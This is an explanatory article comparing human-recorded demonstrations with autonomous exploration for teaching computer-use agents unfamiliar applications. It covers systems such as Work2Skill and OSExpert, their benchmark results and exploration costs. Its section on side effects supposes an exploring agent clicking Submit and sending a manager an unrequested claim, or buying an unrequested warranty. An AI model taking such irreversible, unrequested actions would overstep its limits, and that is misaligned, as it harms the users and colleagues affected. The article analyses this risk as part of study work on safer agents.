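# Human demonstrations versus autonomous exploration for teaching agents new applications

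## How an agent learns an application it does not know

A computer-use agent, often called a GUI (graphical user interface) agent, is an AI model that operates software as a person does, by looking at the screen and issuing clicks, taps and keystrokes. It needs no special connection to a program, so in principle it can use any application that a person can, but it will meet some that its training never covered. It can learn these from a walkthrough that a person records, from published tutorials and manuals, or by clicking through the application on its own and keeping track of what happens.

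Researchers have had some of these options for a few years. *AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) offered both exploration and demonstration for smartphone apps. Ordinary users can now record demonstrations too. With OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, a person performs a workflow, such as filing an expense, once on a Mac and gets back a reusable procedure. Anthropic began rolling out a similar feature for its Claude models in July 2026, according to Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026).

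### What the agent sees and does

The agent works in a loop. It observes the screen, chooses one action, and then observes the result. The agent in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) repeats this until it presses a submit control. The observation is usually a screenshot. Some systems add the accessibility tree, which is the operating system's structured list of the controls on a screen, with their names and roles. The tree might list a control with the name "Submit" and the role "button", so the agent has less to guess from the screenshot. Some applications supply very little of this information.

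Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, write a single step as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, \tau_{<t}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{I})$$

The agent draws its next action $a_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the current screenshot $o_t$, everything it has seen and done so far ($\tau_{<t}$), a written plan $\mathcal{P}$ and the user's instruction $\mathcal{I}$. The model's weights, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. A trajectory is the full sequence of screens and actions in one attempt at a task, $(o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_T, a_T)$.

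Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, treat computer use as a partially observable problem. A screenshot does not directly show the state of files, databases, network connections or the application's memory, so the agent has to infer it from what is visible. After a click on Save, for example, the screen may look the same whether or not the server has stored anything. This limits learning as well as acting, because an agent that learns from screenshots can learn only about what affects the screen.

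### What general training leaves out

In a hypothetical case, an employee asks an agent to claim her train fare through her company's expense application, which the agent has never seen. The screen has a row of unlabelled icons, a short form and a Submit button. Clicking Submit e-mails the claim to the employee's manager and locks the form, after which only the manager can send it back.

In *OSExpert*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to training agents largely on human demonstrations from around 100 digital environments. They argue that what an agent learns there transfers poorly as interfaces and workflows change. For example, a paperclip icon in the expense application might attach a receipt or open a list of past claims. To test for this kind of gap, they built a small word processor with vivid icons and an unusual layout, so that an agent's memory of similar programs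 would help as little as possible.

Yoon and colleagues point out that other functions are hidden behind menus, dialogs, toolbars and keyboard shortcuts. In the expense application, the field for a project code appears only after the user has picked "Travel" from a menu, and nothing on the opening screen shows that it exists. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) observe in *OS-Wizard* that few trajectories exist for specialist software, so general-purpose models have learned little about it. These models then explore it badly when developers use them to collect more trajectories, which keeps the data scarce.

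An agent may also need knowledge that no software vendor could supply. *Work2Skill* (2026) gives the example of the request "submit my reimbursement", which leaves open which internal portal to use, which receipts to attach and what to check first. Suppose a company charges train fares to a project rather than to a department, and its finance office rejects any claim that puts a hotel and a breakfast on one line. The form accepts claims that break these rules without showing an error. Old e-mails contain the rules, and people who have had a claim returned remember them.

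An agent can learn what the paperclip does with one click, but it could click every control in the program without learning where train fares go, because that is a fact about the company rather than the application. Much of the disagreement over how agents should learn comes down to which of these two kinds of knowledge a given task depends on.

### Recording, reading and trying

A demonstration is a record of a person carrying out a task in an application, as screen video, logged inputs or both. In the expense case, software records a colleague filing her own claim. A log of inputs alone would contain entries such as "click, 1140 pixels across, 612 down", which show where she clicked but not which control she used. The recorder in *Work2Skill* therefore puts the video, the mouse and keyboard events and any available accessibility-tree entries on one timeline. The record of that click then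 includes the name and role of the control under the pointer, and the surrounding video frames show what changed.

Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes a recorder that also captures the user's voice. It advises people to talk while they work, because narration can give reasons that the screen does not show, such as why someone skips a step. From the colleague's recording, the agent could learn the route through the form, the project code, and her habit of checking the total against the receipt before she clicks Submit. It would learn nothing about mileage claims or any icon she did not use.

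Published material consists of explanations that people wrote or filmed for other people. The vendor of the expense application might have a help page on attaching receipts and another on what happens after submission. Yoon and colleagues' MAGE system splits a manual into sections and retrieves the ones closest in meaning to the user's request. A planner model then turns those sections into steps that name particular buttons and shortcuts. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) explains that video needs an extra stage to convert the footage into steps that an agent can carry out.

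A tutorial video resembles a demonstration because it also shows a person at work, but the two differ in audience and setting. The colleague records her own company's copy of the application, while the vendor films a standard one. Yoon and colleagues note that manuals can be abstract, or can differ from the real screen because of the software version, user settings or access permissions. For example, the vendor's help page might describe a Withdraw button that this company's administrator has switched off.

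In autonomous exploration, an agent tries an application's controls to learn what they do, either before or apart from the user's task. Liu, Wang and colleagues organise this as a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next. Their agent lists the controls on the opening screen, picks one and acts on it. A feedback module then classifies the new screen as a finished function, a halfway point or an error. To reach an untried branch, the agent restarts the environment and replays the actions that lead there.

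An agent exploring an expense application on its own clicks the paperclip, sees a file picker open, and records that the icon attaches a receipt. It selects "Travel" and finds the project-code field. The surest way for it to learn what Submit does is to click it, but that may submit the report.

Many systems combine the sources. Liu, Ding and colleagues use tutorials to guide exploration. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a model generates practice tasks from a record of random exploration.

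### What a click on Submit can do

Execution is the later phase in which the agent carries out a user's task. An employee who asks the agent to submit a claim wants it to click Submit during execution, but the same click during exploration sends her manager a half-empty claim in her name. That claim is a side effect, meaning a change to data, accounts or other people that the task did not call for. Nobody can therefore sort an application's controls into safe and unsafe without knowing what the agent is there to do. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives shopping examples, such as an item in the cart that nobody requested, or a warranty bought when the user wanted only the product.

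The term "side effect" is older than these agents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used "negative side effects" for damage that follows from an incomplete objective. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. They discussed damage that a system does while still learning separately, under "safe exploration". Their example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The trial click on Submit is a safe-exploration problem in their sense, and its result is a side effect in the sense used here.

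*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) singled out side effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. An action is irreversible if the agent cannot undo its effect from within the application, such as sending a message or making a payment. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) gives sending an e-mail as a clear example.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers a useful test for the many real cases that are less clear. An earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, the agent can already restore it without another person's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. Submit could meet the first condition if the application keeps drafts. It fails the second because only the manager can unlock the form, and it also fails the third once she has read the e-mail.

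A working Withdraw button would help but not solve the problem. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) ran workshops with 12 specialists and identified several complications. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message only for a couple of minutes. An order is easier to cancel before it ships than after. A reversal can also leave traces, such as a confirmation e-mail. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies effects as compensatable when an agent can offset them but not erase them, as when it sends a cancellation after a mistaken notification.

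Under the definition used here, a claim that the agent withdraws after the manager has read about it is still irreversible with respect to what the manager knows. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme could rate it more leniently, because it judges a change that only incidentally triggers a notification by whether the agent can undo the change itself. They also distinguish reversibility from severity. A single stray claim for a pound is irreversible but trivial, and an effect that someone later repairs may still do serious harm in the meantime.

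### Notes and weights

Whatever the source of an agent's knowledge about an application, the formula for a single step has two places for it. The knowledge can enter as text, in the position of the plan $\mathcal{P}$. An agent's app notes are the written knowledge about an application that it keeps after learning and reads when it works. Knowledge can also enter through $\theta$, when developers train the model further on trajectories from the application, which changes its weights.

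App notes can be as short as one line, such as a note that the paperclip icon attaches a receipt. A skill is a set of app notes written as a reusable procedure for one kind of task. For example, a skill that OpenAI's feature drafts from a recording includes when to use the procedure, the values the user must supply, the steps in order and how to check the result. In Anthropic's format, the file starts with a name and a short description, and the model reads the rest only if the description fits the request.

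For the expense application, the inputs to a skill for travel claims would be the date, the amount, the receipt and the project code. Its steps would have the agent choose "Travel" before looking for the project field. Its check would compare the total on the form with the total on the receipt before the agent clicks Submit. In *Work2Skill*, the agent reads the skill during execution but cannot look up omitted details in the recording behind it.

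Knowledge in a skill is easier to correct than knowledge in the model's weights. If the finance office changes its rule about breakfasts, a clerk can open the skill and correct a line. If the old rule is in the weights, developers would have to train the model again or override the rule with a note. But knowledge in the weights takes up no room in the prompt, and the agent does not have to find the right file first.

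Where an agent's knowledge comes from and how it is stored also vary independently. Yoon and colleagues use one manual both to write plans during execution and to generate practice tasks for training. Liu, Wang and colleagues save what their agent finds by exploring as a set of skills, and also fine-tune a small planning model for each application. Human demonstrations supply the content of skill files and much of the general training data. Comparing an agent that explores and then trains with one that watches a person and then writes notes cannot show whether the source of the knowledge or the way it was stored made the difference.

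### Three views and four questions

There are three competing views on how the agent should learn the unfamiliar expense application. One is to have someone who knows the company's rules record a claim as a demonstration. Another is to let the agent explore, which saves people the time of making recordings and lets it try controls that no colleague would think to demonstrate. The third is to give it what people have already published, since someone has probably explained the software before. These views differ on four questions, and a method that does well on one may do badly on another.

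Task success is the easiest of these to measure. Studies usually report the success rate, the percentage of test tasks completed in full. A claim with every field correct except the project code counts as a failure, although some studies also report a partial-credit score. Judging completion still takes some care. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and they assume that such a user would not forgive an unrequested purchase.

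The quality of the notes is separate from the agent's success, because an agent may succeed with poor notes or fail with good ones. Notes can describe a control incorrectly, omit a rule, or follow one example so closely that they don't work for the next expense claim, where the fare is in euros and there are two receipts.

Harm while learning includes the stray claim in the manager's inbox and the exposure of private information, which can happen without the agent clicking anything. Anthropic warns users that its recorder captures everything on the screen, and anything they say, throughout the session.

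The last question is whether one source can replace another. If the company already has a good recording of a train-fare claim, exploration might still teach the agent about mileage, foreign currencies and rejected claims. Or it might only repeat what the recording contains and send the manager a few test claims.

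## The case for showing the agent: recorded human walkthroughs

Supporters of demonstration argue that a recording can show an agent what users leave unsaid. Suppose the company in the expense example has an old portal and a new one. Both accept claims, but the finance office reads only those in the new one. The employee also has two PDFs for her train journey, a booking confirmation and a tax receipt, and only the receipt is acceptable. She asks the agent to "claim my train fare" and mentions none of this, because everybody in her office knows it. A recording would show a colleague opening the new portal, picking the receipt and comparing two totals before clicking Submit.

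*Work2Skill* adds a reason why recordings suit computer-use agents in particular. An agent works through the same screen as the colleague who made the recording, with the same clicks and keystrokes, so it can repeat what she did. A robot that watches a cook, by contrast, has to translate hand movements into gripper movements.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *ShowUI-Aloha* that agents have become good at locating controls but still understand too little of the logic of the software behind them. Office workers use that logic all day, and a background recorder could capture it. Some things are also easier to show than to write down. The guide to OpenAI's *Record & Replay* recommends recording for workflows that depend on the user's preferences.

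The employee might not realise that she needs to tell the agent to "use the new portal and attach the tax receipt", even though typing that takes ten seconds. A reviewer in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* liked recording because it picked up minor preferences that are hard to put in a prompt. It won't pick up all of them, and OpenAI advises users to go through the finished skill and add any hidden preferences that matter, such as naming conventions and default values.

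A recording can also fit several rules at once. Suppose the colleague picks project code 4471. The agent could conclude that train fares always go to 4471, that they go to whichever project the trip was for, or that it can use the first code in the list. It could follow any of these rules without trouble until someone travels for a different project.

### Counting the clicks

The other argument for recordings is about the size of the search they avoid. Suppose every screen in the expense application has 20 controls and a claim takes six clicks. An agent that knows nothing about the application has 20 options at each step, so the number of possible sequences is

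$$20^6 = 64{,}000{,}000$$

If only one sequence of six clicks files the claim correctly, trying every possible sequence at one click per second would take about twelve years. The recording shows the agent the correct sequence.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a much worse explorer than anyone would build. Most of those sequences pass through the same few screens. If the application has 30 screens, it has 600 combinations of screen and control, and the agent needs to try each only once to learn where it leads. Even if each trial takes six clicks, because the agent has to restart and retrace its path as the explorer in *OSExpert* does, mapping the whole application takes 3,600 clicks, or one hour at the same pace. That map would also cover mileage claims and everything else in the application.

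This lower figure is also flawed, because two screens that look identical may behave differently depending on data stored on the server, and a text field accepts far more than 20 inputs. But an agent can often tell whether a click has brought it closer to its goal. If it always could, it would need at most 20 tries at each of the six steps, or 120 in all.

Models also guess well. As a baseline, *Work2Skill* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 286 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of general computer tasks in desktop and web applications, with no notes on how to do them. Human recordings of these tasks averaged about 35 actions. With 20 controls per screen, a blind search over 35 actions would face roughly $10^{45}$ sequences. GPT-5.5 completed 71% of the tasks, in 19 steps on average, so it must already have had a great deal of relevant knowledge.

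A recording probably saves a capable model a few wrong turns in ordinary software, rather than millions of attempts. The step counts fit this reading. With skills written from recordings, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 went from 26 steps per task to 20 on the same set, but GPT-5.5 went from 19 to 26 while completing more tasks. If the skills helped mainly by shortening the search, GPT-5.5 should have needed fewer steps too. Its extra steps may have been checks specified in the skills.

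The search argument is somewhat stronger when a model's guesses fail, as they might on a row of unlabelled icons. But it does not apply to the choice between the two portals. Both accept the claim, so an agent could try all 64 million sequences and still not know which portal the finance office reads. The case for recordings therefore depends much more on what people know about their work than on the number of clicks.

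### From a recording to a skill

A recording helps an agent only if something turns it into usable notes. *Work2Skill*, from October 2026, describes this conversion in unusual detail.

Recording a useful walkthrough begins with working out what the person clicked. When someone demonstrates a task on a remote Linux desktop, a Mac records the video and the inputs, while a program inside the Linux machine looks up what lies under the pointer at each click or drag. Several items usually contain the same point, such as a window, a panel inside it and a button inside the panel. The recorder gives priority to the active window, then to named controls that a user can operate, then to smaller and more deeply nested items, so here it should pick the button.

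Menus are harder because they disappear as soon as the person chooses something. The recorder has to rely on accessibility events from about the same moment. If a target is missing, the recorder can fill it in during export from the nearest specific event within three seconds. The researchers describe these matches as heuristic and did not measure how often they are right. A wrong match would record a control that the person never touched.

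The recorder also groups raw inputs into actions such as clicks, drags and shortcuts, and saves still images around them. An image taken immediately after a click on "Travel" might not yet show the project-code field, so in one mode the recorder waits until the screen has changed and then looked the same in two consecutive samples. If the screen never settles, the recorder can save the current image and flag it for review.

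The resulting folder contains the task instruction, a timed list of actions and any available images, video and input logs. In one recording, the first entry is a left click on a push button labelled "Calendar", 3.9 seconds into the video. The software removes the benchmark's grading information from the task file, so the model that writes the skill has no access to it.

That model reads the instruction first. It must then look at images from the start, the critical moments and the end, if the folder has them. After that, it chooses what else to inspect. It can open up to 20 images at a time, sample a stretch of video (every five seconds by default) or request frames from exact moments. If it cannot tell which icon the colleague clicked, it can open the image of the click and then a later frame to see what happened. The researchers chose this approach because loading a long recording whole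 takes up too much of the model's context, while a fixed selection of frames may leave out the one that matters.

The model writes the skill in the same conversation, so it can return to the recording when it finds a gap in the draft. For example, the step for the project code might not explain where the colleague found the code. The model's instructions are to replace values specific to the demonstration with general descriptions, and to identify controls by meaning rather than position. It should keep any rules for choosing between options, calculations, the required order of steps and the stopping point. Where the recording leaves something uncertain, the skill must either include a check that the agent can make on the screen or state the limitation.

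Finally, a program checks the file's format and whether the model took certain required steps, such as reading the skill back after writing it. It does not check whether the procedure works, and nobody runs the skill at this stage, so a correctly formatted skill that sends the agent to the old portal would pass.

The researchers also tested whether the model benefits from choosing how to work through the evidence. They gave GPT-5.5 the same recordings and tools, but with a longer prompt that prescribed the order of inspection and writing. Skills written with the shorter, freer prompt led to full success on 31 of 64 tasks, compared with 27 for the longer prompt, and took 12.7% more tokens to write. The difference in success is small, and there were few tasks. Both prompts also let the model return to the recording, so the comparison shows little about the value of inspecting evidence on demand.

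### How other systems read a recording

Zhang and colleagues' ShowUI-Aloha recorder films the full screen at 30 frames per second on Windows or macOS and logs mouse and keyboard input. In the raw log, typing "GitHub" produces a separate entry for each key press and release. A cleaning program joins these into one typing action, pairs mouse presses with releases, reconstructs drags and applies backspaces so that the log shows the final text.

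For each cleaned action, the software takes a full-screen image and a close-up around the pointer from the video. It marks a click with a translucent red X and a drag with a red line along its path. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then writes a four-part caption. For a click on the taskbar's search bar, the model describes what is visible, infers that the user wants to search for something, names the action and predicts that the search window will open. The agent can later compare this prediction with what actually happens.

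The model infers the user's intention from the pictures and the preceding actions. For the train fare, it might correctly write that the user is choosing a project code, but it could not determine why she chose that one. It also has to infer what an unlabelled paperclip icon means from its appearance and context. The Work2Skill recorder can look up the control's name instead, if the application supplies one.

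According to *Work2Skill*, Demo2Tutorial, a system by Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), interprets each action from screenshots taken before and after it and produces a tutorial with text and images. The screenshots show a click's effect clearly if it is still visible when the second one is taken, but they would miss a menu that opens and closes between them. Instruction Agent, by Li, Hultquist and colleagues (2025), turns a demonstration into expert instructions for another agent to use.

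ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial both process a recording in a fixed order, interpreting the actions and then writing up the procedure. A fixed order is easier to run on many recordings, but if an early stage skips a frame or misreads an icon, later stages may not recheck the recording.

### What the recordings added

To test its skills, *Work2Skill* collected 350 demonstrations, 286 of the OSWorld-Verified tasks described above and 64 of tasks from MyPCBench. MyPCBench is a benchmark of personal office work and everyday errands on a computer that holds a particular user's information. The recordings averaged about two minutes for MyPCBench and 80 seconds for OSWorld, or roughly eight and a half hours in total. Any that left out key operations or ended in the wrong state were discarded.

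Four models then attempted the tasks, with and without a skill added to their instructions. Each model used skills that it had written itself from the recordings. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models text produced by the ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial methods from the same demonstrations. These are the percentages of tasks that each model completed in full:

| Tasks and model | No notes | ShowUI-Aloha text | Demo2Tutorial text | Work2Skill skill |
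|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyPCBench, GPT-5.5 | 23.44 | 37.50 | 37.50 | 48.44 |
| MyPCBench, Opus 4.8 | 42.19 | 34.38 | 42.19 | 50.00 |
| MyPCBench, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.38 | 12.50 | 9.38 | 20.31 |
| MyPCBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 6.25 | 3.13 | 6.25 | 12.50 |
| OSWorld subset, GPT-5.5 | 70.98 | 69.93 | 76.22 | 78.67 |
| OSWorld subset, Opus 4.8 | 77.97 | 76.57 | 78.67 | 79.37 |
| OSWorld subset, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 32.17 | 30.42 | 32.52 | 36.01 |
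| OSWorld subset, Qwen3.5-9B | 26.92 | 24.13 | 25.52 | 32.52 |

The Work2Skill skills raised the success rate in all eight rows, by very different amounts. GPT-5.5 went from completing 15 of the 64 MyPCBench tasks to completing 31. Opus 4.8 went from 223 of the 286 OSWorld tasks to 227, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

Every model gained more percentage points on MyPCBench than on OSWorld. Supporters of demonstration would expect this, since MyPCBench depends more on a particular user's circumstances. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Opus 4.8 already completed most of the OSWorld tasks and had less room to improve. The two Qwen models had plenty of room to improve on OSWorld but gained only about four and six points. They may have been too weak to carry out the procedures they were given.

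GPT-5.5's partial-credit score on MyPCBench helps explain its large gain. Without notes, it averaged 75 points out of 100 but completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks, usually because it did most of the work and missed a requirement or two. Skills raised the average to 85 and doubled the number of tasks it fully completed.

That doubling may overstate how much the skills help. The researchers also tested the skills on altered versions of the 64 tasks, and they still helped. But GPT-5.5 completed 37.5% of the altered tasks without any notes, compared with 23.44% of the originals. Its average score was almost the same on both sets, so the lower baseline may partly reflect how easily missing one small requirement can prevent full success.

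In the restaurant task that the researchers analyse in detail, the agent had to book a table for ten, deal with three fallback restaurants and save two favourites. Given the text from either of the other methods, GPT-5.5 made the main booking but did not finish the rest, and scored 55 out of 100. With the Work2Skill skill, it met all eight requirements. The skill had it recheck fields that can reset when the agent moves between pages, leave the first restaurant out of the fallbacks, and deal with the fallbacks before the final confirmation.

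None of that is private to an organisation. An agent exploring the booking site could have discovered that the fields reset. The example supports the claim that recordings help, but it is a poor illustration of *Work2Skill*'s opening argument about portals and receipts.

A recording also doesn't always improve results. All four models did slightly worse on the OSWorld tasks with ShowUI-Aloha's text than with no notes, and Opus 4.8 completed five fewer tasks with it on MyPCBench. This is not a fair test of ShowUI-Aloha as a whole, because the comparison used only its descriptions of the actions, without its planner and executor. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on 361 OSWorld-style tasks and report that it beat agents working without demonstrations. The models also received only the words from Demo2Tutorial's tutorials, which normally include images.

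The biggest limitation of the main experiment is that the models attempted the same tasks that people had demonstrated. For example, a model asked to make a booking had a skill based on a recording of someone making that same booking. The skill-writing model had instructions to generalise the details, but the skill still came from a worked solution to the same problem. In practice, an employee who records a train fare one month will want help with a different trip the next month.

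The 350 demonstrations were also better than most companies would get, since the researchers had checked that each one ended correctly. The experiment didn't test an agent that had explored the applications or read their manuals beforehand. It therefore shows that a good recording, read carefully, is better than no notes, but not whether an hour of exploration would have helped as much.

Recording takes little human time but a fair amount of computing. GPT-5.5 used about 335,000 tokens to write the skills for an average MyPCBench task, nearly twice as many as the other two methods needed. Using that many tokens makes much more sense for a claim that someone files every week than for one she files once.

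### Recording a skill on a Mac

The commercial versions hide most of this process from the user. OpenAI released its version on 18 June 2026, according to its changelog, *ChatGPT Business* (2026). It first appeared in the desktop app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Tom's Guide reports that it also works in ChatGPT Work.

The user chooses "Record a skill", adds any helpful context to a suggested prompt and gives permission to record. At this point, OpenAI advises explaining the goal and the inputs that will vary between uses. The user then carries out the workflow. Until the user stops the recording, Codex captures the actions and the window content it needs.

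Codex then drafts a skill that users can inspect and edit, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay*. To use it, the person starts a new conversation and supplies the new values. The agent can act through the browser or a plugin (a packaged connection to another service) instead of repeating the original clicks, so a task that the colleague did by hand may run without the expense application's screen. OpenAI recommends the feature for workflows with stable steps and a clear test of success.

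When it launched, the feature worked only on macOS and was not available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. It also requires Computer Use, the setting that lets Codex operate applications on the screen, so an organisation that turns off Computer Use for its staff also disables recording.

Anthropic released its version on 21 July 2026, according to SMARTmania's Czech news article *ChatGPT teď na Macu může sledovat každý váš klik*. It works in Cowork, the Claude desktop app's mode for carrying out tasks, but not in ordinary chat. Anthropic offers it only on Macs, to customers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans but not the Free or Enterprise plans.

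A recording can last about ten minutes. When the user clicks "Done", Claude receives the video, clicks, typing and any speech. It then proposes a new skill or, if the recording overlaps with an existing skill, a change to that skill. For example, a user who records a hotel claim after a train claim might end up with one broader expense skill. The user can read the proposal before saving or dismissing it. Anthropic does not retain the video and audio, but a set of screenshots stays with the task until the user deletes it.

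If the colleague says "this goes to 4471 because that's the client I visited" while recording, the agent no longer has to choose among three rules for the project code. OpenAI's guide does not mention recording speech, so its users have to type such reasons before or after the demonstration. Both companies tell users to keep passwords and other secrets out of recordings.

In both products, the main safeguard against a bad skill is the person who made the recording. She can easily notice that the skill names the wrong portal, but she may be less likely to notice that it omits a rule she follows without thinking. Neither guide gives a success rate for skills recorded by customers.

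On 13 August 2026 OpenAI released Computer History, which SMARTmania describes as an optional log of clicks, typing, shortcuts and switches between applications on a Mac. It takes no screenshots and records no sound. One stated purpose is to suggest skills based on a person's ordinary work on the computer, so that nobody has to stage a demonstration. But as Zhang and colleagues note of all such recordings, a day's log does not mark where one task ends and the next begins. The software has to separate an expense claim, for example, from an e-mail the user answered halfway through it.

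## The case for letting the agent explore

When a company has just bought its expense application, nobody there can demonstrate it well. The first colleague to file a claim will search through the menus much as an agent would, and a recording of her would include her mistakes. An exploring agent doesn't need anyone who already knows the software. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for exploration because new programs keep appearing and vendors keep updating old ones, often before anyone has collected human data on them.

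Exploration can also reach controls that nobody thought to show. In the rough estimate given earlier, the application had 600 combinations of screen and control, and a claim took six clicks, so a recording of one claim covers 1% of those combinations. The colleague who recorded the claim travels by train and has never opened the mileage form, but an agent that works through every menu will open it.

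If the vendor redesigns the application, the agent can explore it again overnight, whereas a person would have to record the demonstrations again. This advantage is still mostly unproven. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who built the explorer OSExpert, list frequent version changes among their unsolved problems, and they explored each application only once.

### A depth-first search, step by step

OSExpert, from March 2026, is useful to follow in detail because its search is explicit. Before the search starts, a planning model looks at the opening screen and decides whether the program needs a file to work on. If so, the agent can create a simple one, such as a short text or a small table. The agent then tries a few shallow actions to learn how the menus are organised, and puts the top-level menus and controls on a stack, a list where the last entry added is the first taken off. Each entry contains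 a plan for what to try and the actions that lead to where the agent can try it.

The agent then repeats the following steps until the stack is empty:

1. Take the newest entry off the stack.
2. Restart the application and replay the stored actions.
3. Carry out the next step of the plan.
4. Compare the screens before and after, and classify the result as intermediate, final or an error.
5. After an intermediate result, add an entry for each next step worth trying. After a final result, save the route as a skill. After an error, criticise the attempt and try again. After four failures, record that the function could not be completed.

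The model that judges the result separates errors in carrying out a sound plan from errors in the plan itself. The agent makes the first kind when it fails to select the text it meant to select, and the second when it sets out to test the Bold button with no text selected.

Suppose the expense application has a Line menu with three items: Duplicate, Split and Convert. The agent's sample claim has one line, in pounds. Its pass through the menu could go like this:

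| Restart | Route | What happens | Result | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Line | A menu with three items opens | Intermediate | Adds Duplicate, Split and Convert to the stack |
| 2 to 5 | Line, Convert | Nothing changes | Error, four times | Records a failure |
| 6 | Line, Split | A box asks for two amounts | Intermediate | Adds "fill in the amounts and click OK" |
| 7 | Line, Split, amounts, OK | Two lines replace one | Final | Saves a skill |
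| 8 | Line, Duplicate | A copy of the line appears | Final | Saves a skill |

The agent explores depth-first, finishing Split before it looks at Duplicate. Liu, Wang and colleagues preferred this to a breadth-first search, which would open every menu before going deeper into any of them. If the budget runs out halfway, a depth-first search will have produced some complete skills, while a breadth-first search may have produced only a long list of opened menus.

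Their published pseudocode differs from their written description in one respect. It resets the count of failures each time the agent takes an entry off the stack, so the limit of four would never apply. They presumably ran the version in the written description.

The recorded failure in this example is misleading. Convert does nothing because the sample claim is already in pounds, but it would work on a hotel bill in euros. To save time during execution, OSExpert stops early and reports an error if a request matches a function that the agent failed to learn. It would therefore tell an employee with a bill in euros that the agent can't convert it. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a recorded failure may reflect the explorer's limits rather than the software's.

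After the search, the agent proposes longer tasks that combine the functions it has found, and adds the resulting procedures to its skills. A small planning model, fine-tuned for each application, writes a complete plan in one go, so the agent doesn't have to plan again after every click.

### What the skills were worth

Liu, Wang and colleagues wrote 113 tasks to test the result. Thirty were long office or image-editing jobs, 50 used interfaces that agents had probably rarely seen in training, and 33 needed precise mouse control. The tasks covered six applications: three LibreOffice programs, the image editor GIMP, the charting tool Tableau Public and the researchers' own word processor, MiniWord. The researchers ran each agent three times, with at most 30 steps per task.

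| Tasks (number) | Best earlier agent | OSExpert | Fastest earlier agent | OSExpert's time | Human expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, GIMP (6) | 6% | 33% | 139 s | 34 s | 18 s |
| Long, LibreOffice (24) | 8% | 31% | 136 s | 27 s | 25 s |
| Unfamiliar, Tableau (20) | 5% | 25% | 135 s | 28 s | 16 s |
| Unfamiliar, MiniWord (30) | 6% | 37% | 153 s | 44 s | 48 s |
| Precise, GIMP (14) | 7% | 28% | 83 s | 35 s | 22 s |
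| Precise, LibreOffice (19) | 10% | 26% | 138 s | 37 s | 11 s |

The most informative comparison is with Qwen-3-VL-8B, the small model that OSExpert uses to carry out tasks. Based on the percentages, this model completed about 3 of the 113 tasks without the skills and about 34 with them. It did almost as well when it had explored the applications itself as when the much larger GPT-5 had planned and judged the exploration, so a company may not need an expensive model to explore. Even so, OSExpert failed about 70% of the tasks.

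Exploration alone didn't produce the whole gain. OSExpert also used techniques that people had written in advance for precise work, such as calling a segmentation tool to find an object's outline and clicking along it. Without these techniques, it scored 10% on the precise LibreOffice tasks, the same as the small model with no skills. Removing them made no difference on the long tasks, so the case for exploration is stronger there.

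The average times also make OSExpert look somewhat faster than it is, because they include failed attempts. An agent that gives up after five seconds lowers its average as much as one that succeeds in five seconds. When the researchers switched off early stopping, OSExpert took between 61 and 91 seconds per task. It was still faster than any earlier agent in the test, but much slower than the human experts, who had practised the tasks beforehand.

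On four sets of ordinary tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, exploration helped much less. The success rate rose from 27% to 31% in GIMP and from 30% to 35% in the LibreOffice word processor, and did not change in the spreadsheet. The small model already had more knowledge of these tasks, and Liu, Wang and colleagues add that an explorer with few retries can hardly get beyond its model's existing knowledge. This weakens the claim that exploration finds what nobody thought to teach.

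The researchers gave no agent a demonstration of the test tasks. Some of the earlier agents had learned from human demonstrations in their general training, but this experiment used people only as a standard for speed. The researchers had recorded themselves completing the tasks to set that standard, and could have given an agent those recordings. The experiment shows that exploring an application is far better than relying on general training alone, but it can't show whether an agent would have completed more or fewer than 34 tasks after watching a person.

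Liu, Wang and colleagues write that human hints during exploration, and human corrections to the skills afterwards, could still be "extremely vital" in real use. One reason may be that exploring the Line menu teaches the agent how to split a line, but not that the finance office requires it for a hotel and a breakfast.

### The price of a full search

Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate the cost of exploration as

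$$O(M \times N \times T_{\text{node}})$$

where $N$ is the number of functions, $M$ is the average number of steps needed to reach one, and $T_{\text{node}}$ is the average time spent on each step of the search. Twice as many functions should therefore take about twice as long.

This estimate treats the time per step as constant, although an agent that restarts before each step has more to replay the deeper it goes. For a function four steps deep, it replays nothing before the first step, then one action, two and three, or six in total. For one that is eight steps deep it replays 28. With no shared routes, $N$ functions need

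$$N \times \frac{M(M-1)}{2}$$

replayed actions, so doubling the depth of the menus roughly quadruples the replaying. Replaying is cheap compared with asking a large model what to do next, but it still takes time, and every replayed click is a chance for something to go wrong.

The researchers report that a full exploration took 415 search steps for MiniWord, 721 for GIMP, and 210 for the LibreOffice word processor. With GPT-5 models, exploring each application cost about $20 to $50. That seems cheap for a program that a whole office uses, and the company pays it once rather than for each task.

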